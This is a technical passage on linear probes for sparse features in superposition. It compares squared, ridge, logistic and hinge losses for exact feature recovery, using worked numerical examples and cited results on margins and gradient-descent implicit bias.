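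When both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, the discriminant direction gives the lowest possible error rate. Interference from binary features instead takes finitely many values, and an exact probe depends on the largest of them. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-Dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2025) shows that a classifier fitted by squared loss cannot exploit this difference. In the paper's model, an activation is a sum of independent factors, a few of which shift with the class, and the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together. A classifier fitted by squared loss then has the same accuracy on any test set as one fitted to Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances. For the other smooth convex losses the paper considers, including the logistic and squared hinge, this holds only if the factors that shift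 with the class have Gaussian noise.

One of Mai and Liao's experiments has 200 dimensions and 800 training examples. The main factor is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, plus noise that is always +1 or −1, so its sign always identifies the class and a linear probe can read it. A second, weaker factor is 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, plus Gaussian noise. With unlimited data and no penalty, squared loss would give the second factor a third of the weight of the first. The probe would then be wrong about 1.1 per cent of the time, when the main factor's noise pushes toward the wrong class and the Gaussian noise does too by more than two standard deviations. In the experiment, logistic loss was more accurate than squared loss even at the best λ for each. When Mai and Liao gave the main factor Gaussian noise of the same variance, logistic loss had no advantage.

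If a feature's interference is the sum of many small, independent contributions, it is approximately Gaussian. A probe trained with squared loss may then come close to the lowest error rate any linear probe can reach. Exact recovery still depends on the rare states in the tails of the interference distribution.

### Independent features and the pseudoinverse

Suppose that all m features are independent and each is active with the same probability p. Then Cov(x) = p(1 − p)ΦΦᵀ and Cov(x, z_i) = p(1 − p)φ_i, so the ridge solution becomes

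w = (ΦΦᵀ + λ′I)⁻¹φ_i, where λ′ = λ/(p(1 − p)).

The same λ is therefore a much stronger penalty for rare features. For example, at λ = 0.01, λ′ is 0.04 for p = 1/2 and about 1 for p = 0.01.

Without a penalty, w = (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φ_i. This is row i of the pseudoinverse Φ⁺ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹, the standard substitute for an inverse when a matrix is not square (the formula assumes that the feature directions span all d dimensions). When feature i is active alone, the score is

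h_i + c, where h_i = φ_iᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φ_i.

The intercept is p times a number that depends only on the code, so for small p the score is about h_i. Statisticians call h_i the leverage of the feature. It lies between 0 and 1. The leverages of all the features add up to d, the trace of the d × d identity matrix (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ΦΦᵀ.

The average leverage is therefore d/m, which falls below 1/2 once m exceeds 2d. If the leverages are roughly equal, a threshold of 1/2 then misses a typical feature even when that feature is active alone. With ten times as many features as dimensions, a lone active feature scores around 0.1.

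A squared-loss probe can have a good direction even if it fails at a threshold of 1/2. In the code of three unit vectors at 120 degrees, ΦΦᵀ is 1.5 times the identity, so each probe is 2/3 times its feature's own direction. If we ignore the small intercept, an active feature scores 2/3 alone and 1/3 when one other is active, while an inactive feature never scores above 0. A threshold of 1/2 therefore misses every feature that is active together with one other, but a threshold of 1/6 classifies every feature correctly when at most two are active. The same is true of the earlier code of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, where the squared-loss scores are half of those from the feature's own direction. With at most three active features, the active ones score at least 5/14 and the inactive ones at most 3/14.

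Leverage also equals the R² of the best linear score for the feature, because the mean squared error of that score is p(1 − p)(1 − h_i) and the variance of the feature is p(1 − p). In the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, each feature has leverage 1/2, which is why R² was 1/2 for every p. Independent features in superposition therefore have a low R² on average, whether or not thresholds can separate them.

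Shi and colleagues compare the pseudoinverse with probes along the features' own directions, for uncorrelated features of equal variance. When the code is a unit-norm tight frame, meaning unit vectors spread evenly over the dimensions, the pseudoinverse has a total squared error lower by a factor of m/d, which is tenfold with ten features per dimension. For such a code, ΦΦᵀ is m/d times the identity, so both probes for a feature have the same direction. The pseudoinverse reduces the error only by multiplying the scores by d/m, so with a suitable threshold for each probe, both methods identify the same features as active.

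Networks trained with squared error can have very uneven leverages. Borobia and colleagues trained networks with 50 neurons to compute 100 sparse features. The leverages ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, and the output layer was within about 1 per cent of the pseudoinverse. With one feature active and a threshold of 1/2, the network's output identified the active set in 49.1 per cent of trials. For the exact pseudoinverse without an intercept, inactive features cannot cause a false alarm, because their squared scores add up to h_i(1 − h_i), which is at most 1/4, where h_i is the active feature's leverage. Success then depends only on whether h_i is above 1/2. The measured rate is what one would expect if about half the features had leverages above 1/2.

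### Least interference on average

Shrinking a probe shrinks the interference and the signal together, so a fair comparison fixes the signal. Borobia and colleagues consider all weight vectors g with g·φ_i = 1 and look for the smallest sum of squared interferences, Σ_{j≠i}(g·φ_j)². Including the feature's own response, the sum over all features is gᵀΦΦᵀg, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 = (g·φ_i)² ≤ (gᵀΦΦᵀg)h_i.

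The full sum is at least 1/h_i, so the interference part is at least 1/h_i − 1. Only g = (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φ_i/h_i reaches this minimum. This is row i of the pseudoinverse divided by its leverage h_i, called the gain-calibrated pseudoinverse. The paper's first version gave the plain pseudoinverse as the minimiser, and the second version corrects this. Signal processing engineers have used the same optimisation since 1969 to receive a signal from one direction while suppressing signals from others.

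For a feature with leverage 1/2 the smallest possible sum is 1, and for one with leverage 0.01 it is 99. Averaging over all features and pairs gives the lower bound (m − d)/(d(m − 1)) quoted earlier, which a code reaches exactly when all its leverages equal d/m. Average interference is therefore low when the leverages are nearly equal, as they are in random codes without any training. In the comparison, random codes were within 0.05 per cent of the bound, while the 40 released matrices were between 0.6 and 20 per cent above it. Sparse autoencoders fitted to a randomly initialised copy of one model stayed within 0.7 per cent of the bound, so the fitting procedure alone does not seem to cause the excess.

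Being at the bound doesn't make the features separable, as the earlier code with two features on each of d perpendicular vectors showed. There the code was at fault, and no probe could have succeeded. A different example shows squared loss missing an exact readout even though the features are independent, equally likely and represented by unit vectors:

φ1 = (1, 0), φ2 = (0, 1), φ3 = (12/13, 5/13).

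Thresholding the first coordinate at 0.96 recovers feature 1 in all eight combinations, because the coordinate is at most 12/13 ≈ 0.92 without feature 1 and at least 1 with it. The unpenalised squared-loss weights are (97/169, −30/169), whatever the value of p. With these weights, features 1, 2 and 3 contribute about 0.57, −0.18 and 0.46 to the score. Excluding the intercept, the state with only feature 3 active scores 0.46, and the state with features 1 and 2 active scores 0.40. Feature 1 is active only in the lower-scoring state, so no threshold on this score recovers it in all eight combinations.

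After calibration, the squared-loss probe has interferences of −0.31 and 0.80 from features 2 and 3, compared with 0 and 0.92 for the exact rule. Their squares add up to 0.74 instead of 0.85, so these weights give a lower squared loss. But when every combination of features can occur, a threshold can recover the feature exactly only if the absolute interferences add up to less than 1. They add up to 1.11 for the squared-loss probe and 0.92 for the exact rule. Squared loss penalises one large interference more than several moderate ones with the same total, while the worst case depends only on that total.

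Unequal feature frequencies widen the gap between squared loss and exact recovery. When features are independent, squared loss weights the squared interference from feature j by its variance, p_j(1 − p_j). A feature active in one of every 10,000 inputs therefore gets about 1/900 the weight of one active in one of every ten. Both features matter equally for exact recovery, because a single state containing either one can produce an error.

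### What the penalty changes

Adding λ to every variance matters most where the variance is small. In the running example, λ = 2 raises the second coordinate's variance from 0.25 to 2.25 and the first's from 18.25 to 20.25. The weight on the second coordinate, which caused the errors, therefore falls from 0.401 to 0.036, while the weight on the first rises from 0.043 to 0.060. The table gives the score for feature 1 in each state.

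| λ | (0, 0) inactive | (0, 1) inactive | (1, 0) active | (1, 1) active | (11, 1) active | Error rate at 1/2 | Lowest error rate at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.191 | 0.593 | 0.235 | 0.636 | 1.068 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.474 | 0.309 | 0.528 | 1.071 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.379 | 0.376 | 0.440 | 1.051 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.429 | 1.025 | 30% | 0% |
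| 10 | 0.386 | 0.395 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.878 | 30% | 0% |

The weights are proportional to (0.14 + 1.25λ, 1.3 + 0.15λ). When λ is above 1.16/1.1 ≈ 1.055, the first weight exceeds the second and every active state scores higher than every inactive one. At λ = 2, any threshold between 0.369 and 0.392 gives exact recovery. A threshold of 1/2 does not give exact recovery for any λ. The score of the active state (1, 0) is 0.5 − 1.5w₁ − 0.5w₂, which is always below 1/2 because both weights are positive.

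The usual ways of choosing λ would not find the exact probe here. With plenty of data, the mean squared error on new inputs is lowest at λ = 0. With a threshold of 1/2, the error rate is lowest, at 10 per cent, for λ between about 0.10 and 0.24. As λ grows further, the error rate rises to 30 per cent before the direction becomes exact. Only a search over both λ and the threshold would show that the larger penalties are better.

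As λ grows, the direction approaches that of Cov(x, z_i), which is also the direction of the difference between the group means. In this example, the limiting direction has a margin of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5. For independent features with equal probabilities, the limit is the feature's own direction φ_i. In the example with φ3 = (12/13, 5/13), that direction gives exact recovery, and the penalty corrects the order once λ′ exceeds 22/13, or about 1.69.

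The same mechanism can also make a probe fail. Feature 3 in the running example equals the second coordinate, so the unpenalised probe has weights (0, 1) and recovers its value exactly. With a penalty, the weights are proportional to (1.15λ, 3.24 + 0.25λ), because the penalty removes weight from the low-variance coordinate, which carries the information about feature 3. The threshold of 1/2 fails once λ exceeds about 0.59. Above 3.6, the inactive state (1, 0) scores higher than the active state (0, 1), and no threshold separates them correctly. Values of λ between 1.055 and 3.6 order the states correctly for both features 1 and 3, while values outside that range fail for one of them.

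### When the ridge probe is exact

Ridge regression succeeds when some linear score equals the feature's value in every state that occurs. That score has zero squared loss, so the unpenalised optimum also has zero loss and equals the feature's value in each of these states. A threshold of 1/2 then identifies when the feature is active.

As with the hinge loss, a probe makes no errors if its average loss is small enough, even if the loss is not zero. A score that misclassifies a state is off by at least 1/2, which adds at least q/4 to the mean squared error, where q is the probability of the rarest state. Any probe with a mean squared error below q/4 is therefore exact. In the running example, q/4 is 0.025. No linear score equals the value of feature 2 in every state, but the unpenalised optimum has a mean squared error of 0.0014, so it classifies every state correctly. Its scores are between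 −0.06 and 0.08 for the inactive states and 0.99 for the active state.

The same argument gives a range of safe penalties. If a score with weight vector u recovers the values exactly, the minimum of the ridge objective is at most λ‖u‖², so thresholding at 1/2 classifies every state correctly when λ is below q/(4‖u‖²). For feature 3 this guarantees success up to λ = 0.025, although the probe works up to 0.59. With thousands of features, the probability q of the rarest state is so small that the guarantee has little practical use.

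When there are more features than dimensions and every sparse combination can occur, linear probes cannot recover the value of every feature. Identifying the active features then depends on whether the interference is small enough for a recalibrated threshold to work. When at most k features are active, one can check whether such a threshold exists with the sorting test of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, using the ridge weights instead of the feature's own direction. Keeping every interference below 1/(2k − 1) of the signal is sufficient for the threshold to exist.

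The threshold may have to move far from 1/2. Borobia and colleagues drew random codes with 65,536 features in 256 dimensions and read each feature along its own direction, with the signal scaled to 1. With two features active, a threshold of 1/2 recovered the whole active set in at least 95 per cent of trials, although the typical error in each score was 0.088. An unpenalised squared-loss probe has nearly the same direction, but the average leverage in such a code is 1/256, so the probe's score for a lone active feature is about 0.004 before the intercept is added. A threshold of 1/2 would therefore classify almost every feature as inactive on every sparse input.

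## Logistic loss

The ridge probe for feature 1 failed because squared loss penalises the state (11, 1) for scoring too high. Logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)) for a state with label y and score s, keeps falling as a score with the correct sign grows in magnitude.

The logistic loss comes from a probability model. Suppose that a feature is active with probability σ(w·x + c) when the activation is x, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) rises from 0 to 1. Equivalently, the log-odds, defined as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "active" to the probability of "inactive", are a linear function of x. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so minimising its average gives the maximum-likelihood weights. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1/2 and is the natural threshold.

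If z is the feature's value (0 or 1), the gradient of the average loss is

E[(σ(s) − z)x] for w, and E[σ(s) − z] for c.

Each state affects the weights in proportion to its frequency and to the gap between the predicted probability and the true value. For (11, 1), this gap is almost zero once the first weight is moderately positive.

### No finite optimum on separable states

If an exact probe exists, the average logistic loss has no minimum. Let (w*, c*) be an exact probe, so that u* = y(w*·x + c*) is positive in every state. At any weights, the slope of the average loss in the direction (w*, c*) is −E[σ(−ys)u*]. Both σ(−ys) and u* are positive in every state, so the slope is always negative and no finite point can be a minimum.

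In the running example, the score a(2x₁ − 1) is exact for every positive a. Its average loss is 0.25 at a = 1, 0.005 at a = 5 and 0.00004 at a = 10, although the verdicts are the same each time. Since the weights grow without limit, it is more useful to study their direction, which depends on the algorithm.

### The direction that gradient descent takes

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the separator with the largest margin. Neither the margin nor the size of the weights appears in the objective. After t steps the weights are

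w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector with ys ≥ 1 in every state (the hard-margin solution), and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets.

The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. Once every state is on the correct side, each contributes roughly e^(−ys) to the gradient. As the weights grow, the states with the smallest ys outweigh the others, so the weights end up as a positive combination of the states nearest to the boundary. This condition also characterises the largest-margin separator.

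Putting this form into the gradient equations for the running example gives, for small steps of size η and large t,

w ≈ (2 ln(ηt) − ln 50, ln 2), c ≈ ln 5 − ln(ηt).

The growing part is proportional to (2, 0) with intercept −1, which is the rule "first coordinate above 1/2". The second weight settles at ln 2, about 0.69, and never disappears. It only becomes small relative to the first, which grows logarithmically. With a step size of 0.1 the formula gives:

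| Steps | Average loss | Angle of w from the first axis | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 4.0° | 0.464 |
| 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7° | 0.485 |
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.8° | 0.493 |

The loss falls like 1/t in the number of steps t, but the gap between the margin and its limit of 0.5 shrinks only like 1/ln t. Halving that gap therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

Soudry and colleagues analyse scores without an intercept. Appending a constant 1 to every activation adds an intercept c, but gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + c² instead of ‖w‖² under the same constraints. In the running example, both problems have the same solution. If we add the vector (10, 20) to all five activations, the distances between them stay the same, but the limiting weights become about (4.04, −2.04). The probe is still exact, but its margin is 0.22 instead of 0.50. Centring the activations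 first reduces this effect.

The limiting direction of the weights can depend on the optimiser. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, momentum and stochastic gradients led to the same direction, while Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight separately, reached zero training error with weights in a different direction.

Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that losses whose tails fall like a power of the score do not lead to the largest margin. Among the faster-falling tails they study, exponential tails give the best rate with a fixed step size, but that rate is still 1/log t. If the steps grow as the gradient shrinks, the rate for exponential loss improves to log t/√t. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the 1/log t result to constant steps of any size, including steps so large that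 the loss goes up and down at first.

### Exact recovery comes much sooner

Exact recovery takes finitely many steps, because the average loss tends to zero and a small enough average loss rules out any error. In the running example, standard theory guarantees that the loss falls steadily for step sizes up to about 0.32. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.3, the first step gives w = (0.375, 0.045) and c = 0, and the inactive state (0, 1) is misclassified because it scores above 0. After the third step, w = (0.463, 0.063) and c = −0.076, and all five classifications are correct, although the average loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.48 and the margin is 0.03.

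A much larger step size of 100 reaches exact recovery even faster. The first step raises the average loss to 1.78, because it puts the score of (0, 1) on the wrong side by 15. The second step gives w = (125, 5) and c = −30, which is exact with a margin of 0.20 and an average loss of about 10⁻¹². Progress towards the largest margin then practically stops, since moving the score of (0, 1) by one more unit would take about six billion steps.

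Tyurin (2024), in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm*, explains this behaviour. When the steps are very large, σ(s) is close to 0 or 1 in almost every state, so only misclassified states change the weights. Gradient descent then becomes a batch version of the perceptron, which corrects a linear rule by adding or subtracting the examples it gets wrong. Tyurin observes that larger steps can find a separator sooner while giving higher losses, and concludes that the logistic loss is an unreliable measure of how close a probe is to classifying everything correctly. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) extends the comparison to more than two classes and to finite step sizes.

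Much of the recent theory concerns a different event, the moment after which the loss never rises again. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) bounds the time to reach it by a multiple of the step size η. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, reduce this bound to a power of ln η, so gradient descent with step size 1/ε reaches loss ε in a number of steps that grows only like a power of ln(1/ε). Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, show that the worst-case time is exactly of order (ln η) to the power min(n − 2, d − 2) for a fixed number n of examples and a small enough fixed margin. In their simulation with three examples in three dimensions, the loss keeps oscillating after all three examples are on the correct side. These bounds therefore give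 little information about how soon a probe becomes exact.

A more relevant figure is 1/γ², where γ is the margin after scaling the activations to length at most 1. Gong and Li cite a proof that steps adapted to the current loss need on the order of 1/γ² iterations, and that no method using only gradients of the whole dataset can do better in the worst case. In the running example, with the constant 1 appended to the activations, 1/γ² is about 600, so two or three steps is far below the worst case.

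### Adding a penalty

With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and an unpenalised intercept, the optimum is finite whenever both labels occur. The objective equals ln 2 when w and c are zero, so the optimal weights satisfy ‖w‖² ≤ 2 ln 2/λ. Setting the gradient to zero gives

λw = E[(z − σ(s))x] and E[σ(s)] = E[z].

As λ falls to zero, the optimal weights grow and their direction tends to that of the largest-margin separator. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves this for scores without an intercept. Among long weight vectors of equal length, the one with the largest margin has the lowest loss, because the states nearest the boundary contribute most of the loss. Leaving the intercept out of the penalty removes the earlier problem with shifted activations. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows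 that, for convex losses that decrease to zero, gradient descent converges in direction if and only if the penalised optima do, and that both converge to the same direction.

As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predicted probability approaches the feature's frequency π in every state. The first equation then becomes λw ≈ E[(z − π)x], which is Cov(x, z). The direction of w therefore approaches that of the difference between the class means, as in ridge regression. In the running example, this is (1.25, 0.15) up to scale.

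As with a heavy ridge penalty, the probe then orders the states correctly but puts the boundary in the wrong place. The fitted intercept makes the average score zero, and the high score of (11, 1) pulls that average up. Multiplied by λ, the scores are approximately:

| State | Feature 1 | Score × λ | Verdict at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | inactive | −3.20 | inactive |
| (0, 1) | inactive | −3.05 | inactive |
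| (1, 0) | active | −1.95 | inactive |
| (1, 1) | active | −1.80 | inactive |
| (11, 1) | active | 10.70 | active |

The probe misses (1, 0) and (1, 1), which make up 30 per cent of inputs, although any threshold between −3.05 and −1.95 on this scale would classify every input correctly.

Reducing λ corrects the intercept. The probe classifies (1, 1) correctly once λ falls below about 0.27, and (1, 0) once it falls below about 0.11. Below the second value, the probe recovers the feature exactly at the natural threshold, which ridge regression never did for this feature. The probe's direction is correct at every positive λ, because the optimality conditions imply that the first weight exceeds the absolute value of the second.

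The penalised optimum is also easier to reach than the largest margin. In *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) show that gradient descent with small steps needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the condition number κ, the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to its smallest. On separable data, large steps reduce the number needed to about √κ.

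### States that no probe separates

If the hulls of the active and inactive states overlap, the unpenalised optimum is usually finite too. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) describes it as finite and unique when the activations vary in every direction. The exception is when the hulls only touch. For example, if all three features of the 120-degree code can be active together, the hulls for feature 1 meet only at the zero activation, which the all-active and empty states share. Lengthening w along φ1 still lowers the loss in all the other states, so the weights diverge. Large steps are also riskier without separability, because gradient descent can settle into a cycle instead of reaching the optimum.

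At a finite unpenalised optimum the gradient is zero, so

E[σ(s)x] = E[zx] and E[σ(s)] = E[z].

At the optimum, weighting every activation by its predicted probability gives the same mean in each coordinate as weighting it by the true label. If the true log-odds are linear in x, as in the standard example of two Gaussian groups with equal covariance, the true probabilities satisfy these equations, and thresholding them at 1/2 gives the lowest possible error rate. When the log-odds are not linear, the equations still hold at the optimum, but they don't measure how many activations the probe misclassifies.

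A one-dimensional example shows how far the two aims can diverge. Suppose 50 per cent of inputs have no active feature, 49 per cent have only feature 1 active, and 1 per cent have only feature 2 active. The features' directions are 1 and M, so the three activations are 0, 1 and M. If M is greater than 1, the activation for feature 1 lies between the two activations where it is inactive, so the best linear rule, which predicts that feature 1 is active above 1/2, is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs.

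Write σ₁ and σ_M for the predicted probabilities at the activations 1 and M. The matching condition is

0.49(1 − σ₁) = 0.01 M σ_M.

If the optimum predicts too high a probability at M, it must predict too low a probability at 1, and this shortfall grows with M. At M = 10, the optimum predicts a probability of 0.80 at activation 1, so it makes only the unavoidable error. At M = 40, it predicts 0.49 at activation 1 and 0.62 at M, which misclassifies both and gives an error rate of 50 per cent. The optimum begins to misclassify activation 1 at M ≈ 26.

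Distant errors nevertheless have less influence than under squared loss. A state's contribution to the logistic gradient is its activation multiplied by a gap of at most 1, so for given weights it grows in proportion to the activation's length. Under squared loss, the activation is multiplied by the error in the score, which also grows with the activation, so the contribution grows with the square of the length. Neither contribution has an upper limit. In the one-dimensional case the difference is modest, since the squared-loss probe starts to miss feature 1 at M = 21.

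### Choosing the penalty by validation

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, fit penalised logistic probes to language-model activations and choose λ separately for each model, layer and concept. They want to steer the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations. They use a penalty for the reason given above. In 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer, a linear classifier reached zero training error, so an unpenalised fit would have no finite solution. They treat this count as a diagnostic because some of the fits gave convergence warnings.

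The procedure has four steps.

1. Standardise each coordinate of the activation to mean 0 and variance 1, using the training examples only.
2. Fit the probe for 100 values of λ, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, where n is the number of training examples.
3. Keep the λ with the highest accuracy on separate validation examples. The search starts with the heaviest penalty and changes its choice only for a strict improvement, so ties go to the heavier penalty.
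4. Refit on the training and validation examples together, reducing λ in proportion to the larger sample so that the balance between the penalty and the summed loss stays the same.

Using accuracy in step 3 avoids a problem with validation loss, which can rise even while accuracy improves. If the largest-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows with the weights, and Soudry and colleagues prove that the validation loss then rises at least in proportion to log t. They observed the same pattern in an image classifier, whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 while its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent.

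Validation accuracy tests the intercept as well as the direction. In the running example, it would rule out the heavy-penalty probe that misses 30 per cent of inputs. But it does not measure the margin, and when several penalties give the same accuracy, the tie-breaking rule determines which one is chosen.

Standardising makes this matter more in the running example. It divides each heavy-penalty weight by the variance of its coordinate, which changes the direction of the weights from (1.25, 0.15) to about (0.07, 0.60). That direction scores the inactive state (0, 1) above the active state (1, 0), so with a heavy penalty the probe gets the order of the two states wrong as well as the intercept. The probe is exact only when λ is below about 0.0025.

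With 1,000 training examples in the true proportions, the candidate values of λ run from 10 to 0.00001 in steps of about 15 per cent. The search would keep the first value below 0.0025, since no later one can improve on perfect accuracy. Refitting with Gao and colleagues' split, in which the validation set is a quarter the size of the training set, lowers λ by a fifth. The final probe is exact, but its margin in the original coordinates is at most about 0.1, whereas a much smaller λ would bring the margin close to 0.5. If (1, 0) were missing from the validation examples, the search could select a heavier penalty that misclassifies it.

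## Hinge and squared hinge losses

Logistic loss keeps decreasing as a correct score grows, so it has no finite optimum on separable states. For a score s and a label y = ±1, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ys), and the squared hinge loss is its square. Both instead reach zero when s has the same sign as y and a size of at least 1. Otherwise, the hinge loss grows linearly with the shortfall 1 − ys, and the squared hinge loss grows quadratically. A probe that minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights is a linear support vector machine (SVM).

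### Zero loss means exact recovery

An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number that counts towards it is zero. The average of either loss is therefore zero exactly when

w·x + c ≥ 1 in every active state and w·x + c ≤ −1 in every inactive state.

These are the conditions of the linear programme that tests separability. So if a feature is separable, the unpenalised optima of both losses are the exact probes, scaled so that the smallest ys is at least 1, regardless of how often each state occurs.

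Squared loss is zero only if ys equals 1 in every state, which is value recovery on the −1 and +1 scale. *Iterative regularization in classification via hinge loss diagonal descent* (2022) describes the step from regression to classification as replacing equations with inequalities. Hinge loss is zero whenever ys is at least 1 in every state, so the exact score 2x₁ − 1 in the running example has zero hinge loss but a large squared loss.

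The difference matters most in superposition, where linear probes cannot recover the values of all the features. In the earlier code of 50 unit vectors in 25 dimensions, with at most three features active, the inner product with a feature's direction is at least 5/7 when the feature is active and at most 3/7 when it is not. The probe w = 7φ_i, c = −4 maps these bounds to 1 and −1, so all 50 probes have zero hinge loss.

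More than one exact probe can have zero loss. In the running example, 2x₁ − 1 and 22x₁ + 20x₂ − 21 both do, but their margins are 0.5 and 0.03. Without a penalty, the optimiser determines which probe training produces. Gradient descent on the hinge loss, starting from zero with a step size of 10, reaches w = (25, 2), c = −5 after two steps and stops there because every state has zero loss. The margin of this probe is 0.12. *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss* (2020) proposes a modified hinge loss that has a nonzero gradient at such points, so the margin keeps rising to its maximum.

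### The hard-margin problem

The standard way to choose among the zero-loss probes is to take the one with the shortest weight vector:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to ys ≥ 1 in every state.

This is the hard-margin problem. A state's distance from the decision boundary is ys/‖w‖, and the nearest state has ys = 1 at the solution, so the margin γ equals 1/‖w‖. The shortest weight vector therefore gives the largest margin. For feature 1 in the running example, the solution is w = (2, 0) and c = −1, with a margin of 1/2.

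Unpenalised squared loss failed to find an exact readout of feature 1 for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (12/13, 5/13). The hard-margin solution for these directions is w = (26, 0), c = −25. Its weight vector is so long because the margin is only 1/26.

Researchers add the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss, with a small λ. In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie prove for both hinge losses that the direction of the penalised optimum tends to that of the largest margin as λ approaches 0, when scores have no separate intercept. In this limit, the smallest ys must approach 1, because otherwise a scaled exact probe would have a lower objective. Among probes whose smallest ys is 1, the penalty favours the shortest. The paper adds that polynomial losses and linear discriminant analysis need not have this property.

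### The first coordinate of the running example

The two losses approach the hard-margin solution differently, and the first coordinate of the running example is enough to show how. Feature 1 is inactive at 0 (probability 0.5) and active at 1 (probability 0.3) and 11 (probability 0.2). The penalty is (λ/2)w², with no penalty on the intercept.

**Squared hinge.** For λ up to 6, the activation 11 has no loss at the optimum, and the objective is

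0.5(1 + c)² + 0.3(1 − w − c)² + (λ/2)w².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

c = −0.25 − 0.375w and w = 0.75/(0.375 + λ).

The boundary −c/w lies at 0.5 + λ/3. When λ is below 1.5, the boundary is below 1 and the probe is exact. The boundary reaches the midpoint 0.5 only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

With the plain hinge loss, the best intercept is −1 for w between 2/11 and 2. Raising the intercept would add 0.5 to the loss at activation 0 for each unit of increase and remove only 0.3 at activation 1, while lowering it would add loss at activation 1 and remove none elsewhere. The objective is then 0.3(2 − w) + (λ/2)w², which is lowest at w = 0.3/λ. The hinge loss reaches zero at w = 2, so increasing w further would only increase the penalty. The optimum is therefore w = 2, c = −1 for every positive λ up to 0.15. Above that value the boundary moves to λ/0.3, and the probe stays exact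 until λ reaches 0.3.

| λ | Squared hinge: w | Squared hinge: boundary | Hinge: w | Hinge: boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 0.503 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |

A boundary at 1 or beyond misses the active state at 1.

The limits on λ, 1.5 for the squared hinge and 0.3 for the hinge, are not directly comparable, because λ weights the penalty relative to the loss and squaring the loss changes its units. Defining the squared hinge with a factor of 1/2 would lower its limit to 0.75 without changing the available probes. The losses can be compared at equal w instead. The squared hinge probe is exact for w above 0.4, and the hinge probe for w above 1. At a given w below 2, the hinge puts the whole shortfall on the rarer activation 1, while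 the squared hinge divides it between the two sides.

With both coordinates of the running example, the hinge probe equals the hard-margin solution for λ up to 0.1 and is exact for λ below 0.3. The squared hinge probe is exact for λ below about 1.03.

### Why the hinge solution stops moving

At a penalised optimum, the penalty's pull towards zero balances the pull of the states:

λw = Σ α_i y_i x_i and Σ α_i y_i = 0,

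where α_i is the probability P_i of state i times the steepness of its loss. For the squared hinge, α_i = 2P_i(1 − ys) when the state falls short, and zero otherwise. If every state had ys of at least 1, the right side would be zero, and so would w. At every positive λ, some state must therefore fall short, and the probe cannot be the hard-margin solution.

The hinge has a corner at ys = 1, where its steepness can take any value from 0 to 1. A state exactly on the margin can therefore have any α_i from 0 to P_i with zero loss. Hastie, Rosset and colleagues use these conditions in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine* to follow the optimum as λ changes. The hard-margin solution remains optimal as long as the balance can be met with every α_i at most P_i.

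We can calculate when that happens. Let a and b be the nearest points of the active and inactive hulls, and write each as a weighted average of states with weights μ_i. The hard-margin weights are (a − b)/(2γ²), so the balance needs α_i = λμ_i/(2γ²). This stays within the caps when

λ ≤ 2γ²P_i/μ_i for every state in the two averages.

If several sets of averages give nearest points, the limit is the largest λ that any of them allows. In the one-coordinate example, a and b are single states, γ is 1/2, and the rarer of the two states has probability 0.3, which gives the limit of 0.15. For the code with φ3 = (12/13, 5/13) and all eight combinations equally likely, the limit is 1/1872, because a small margin requires a very small penalty.

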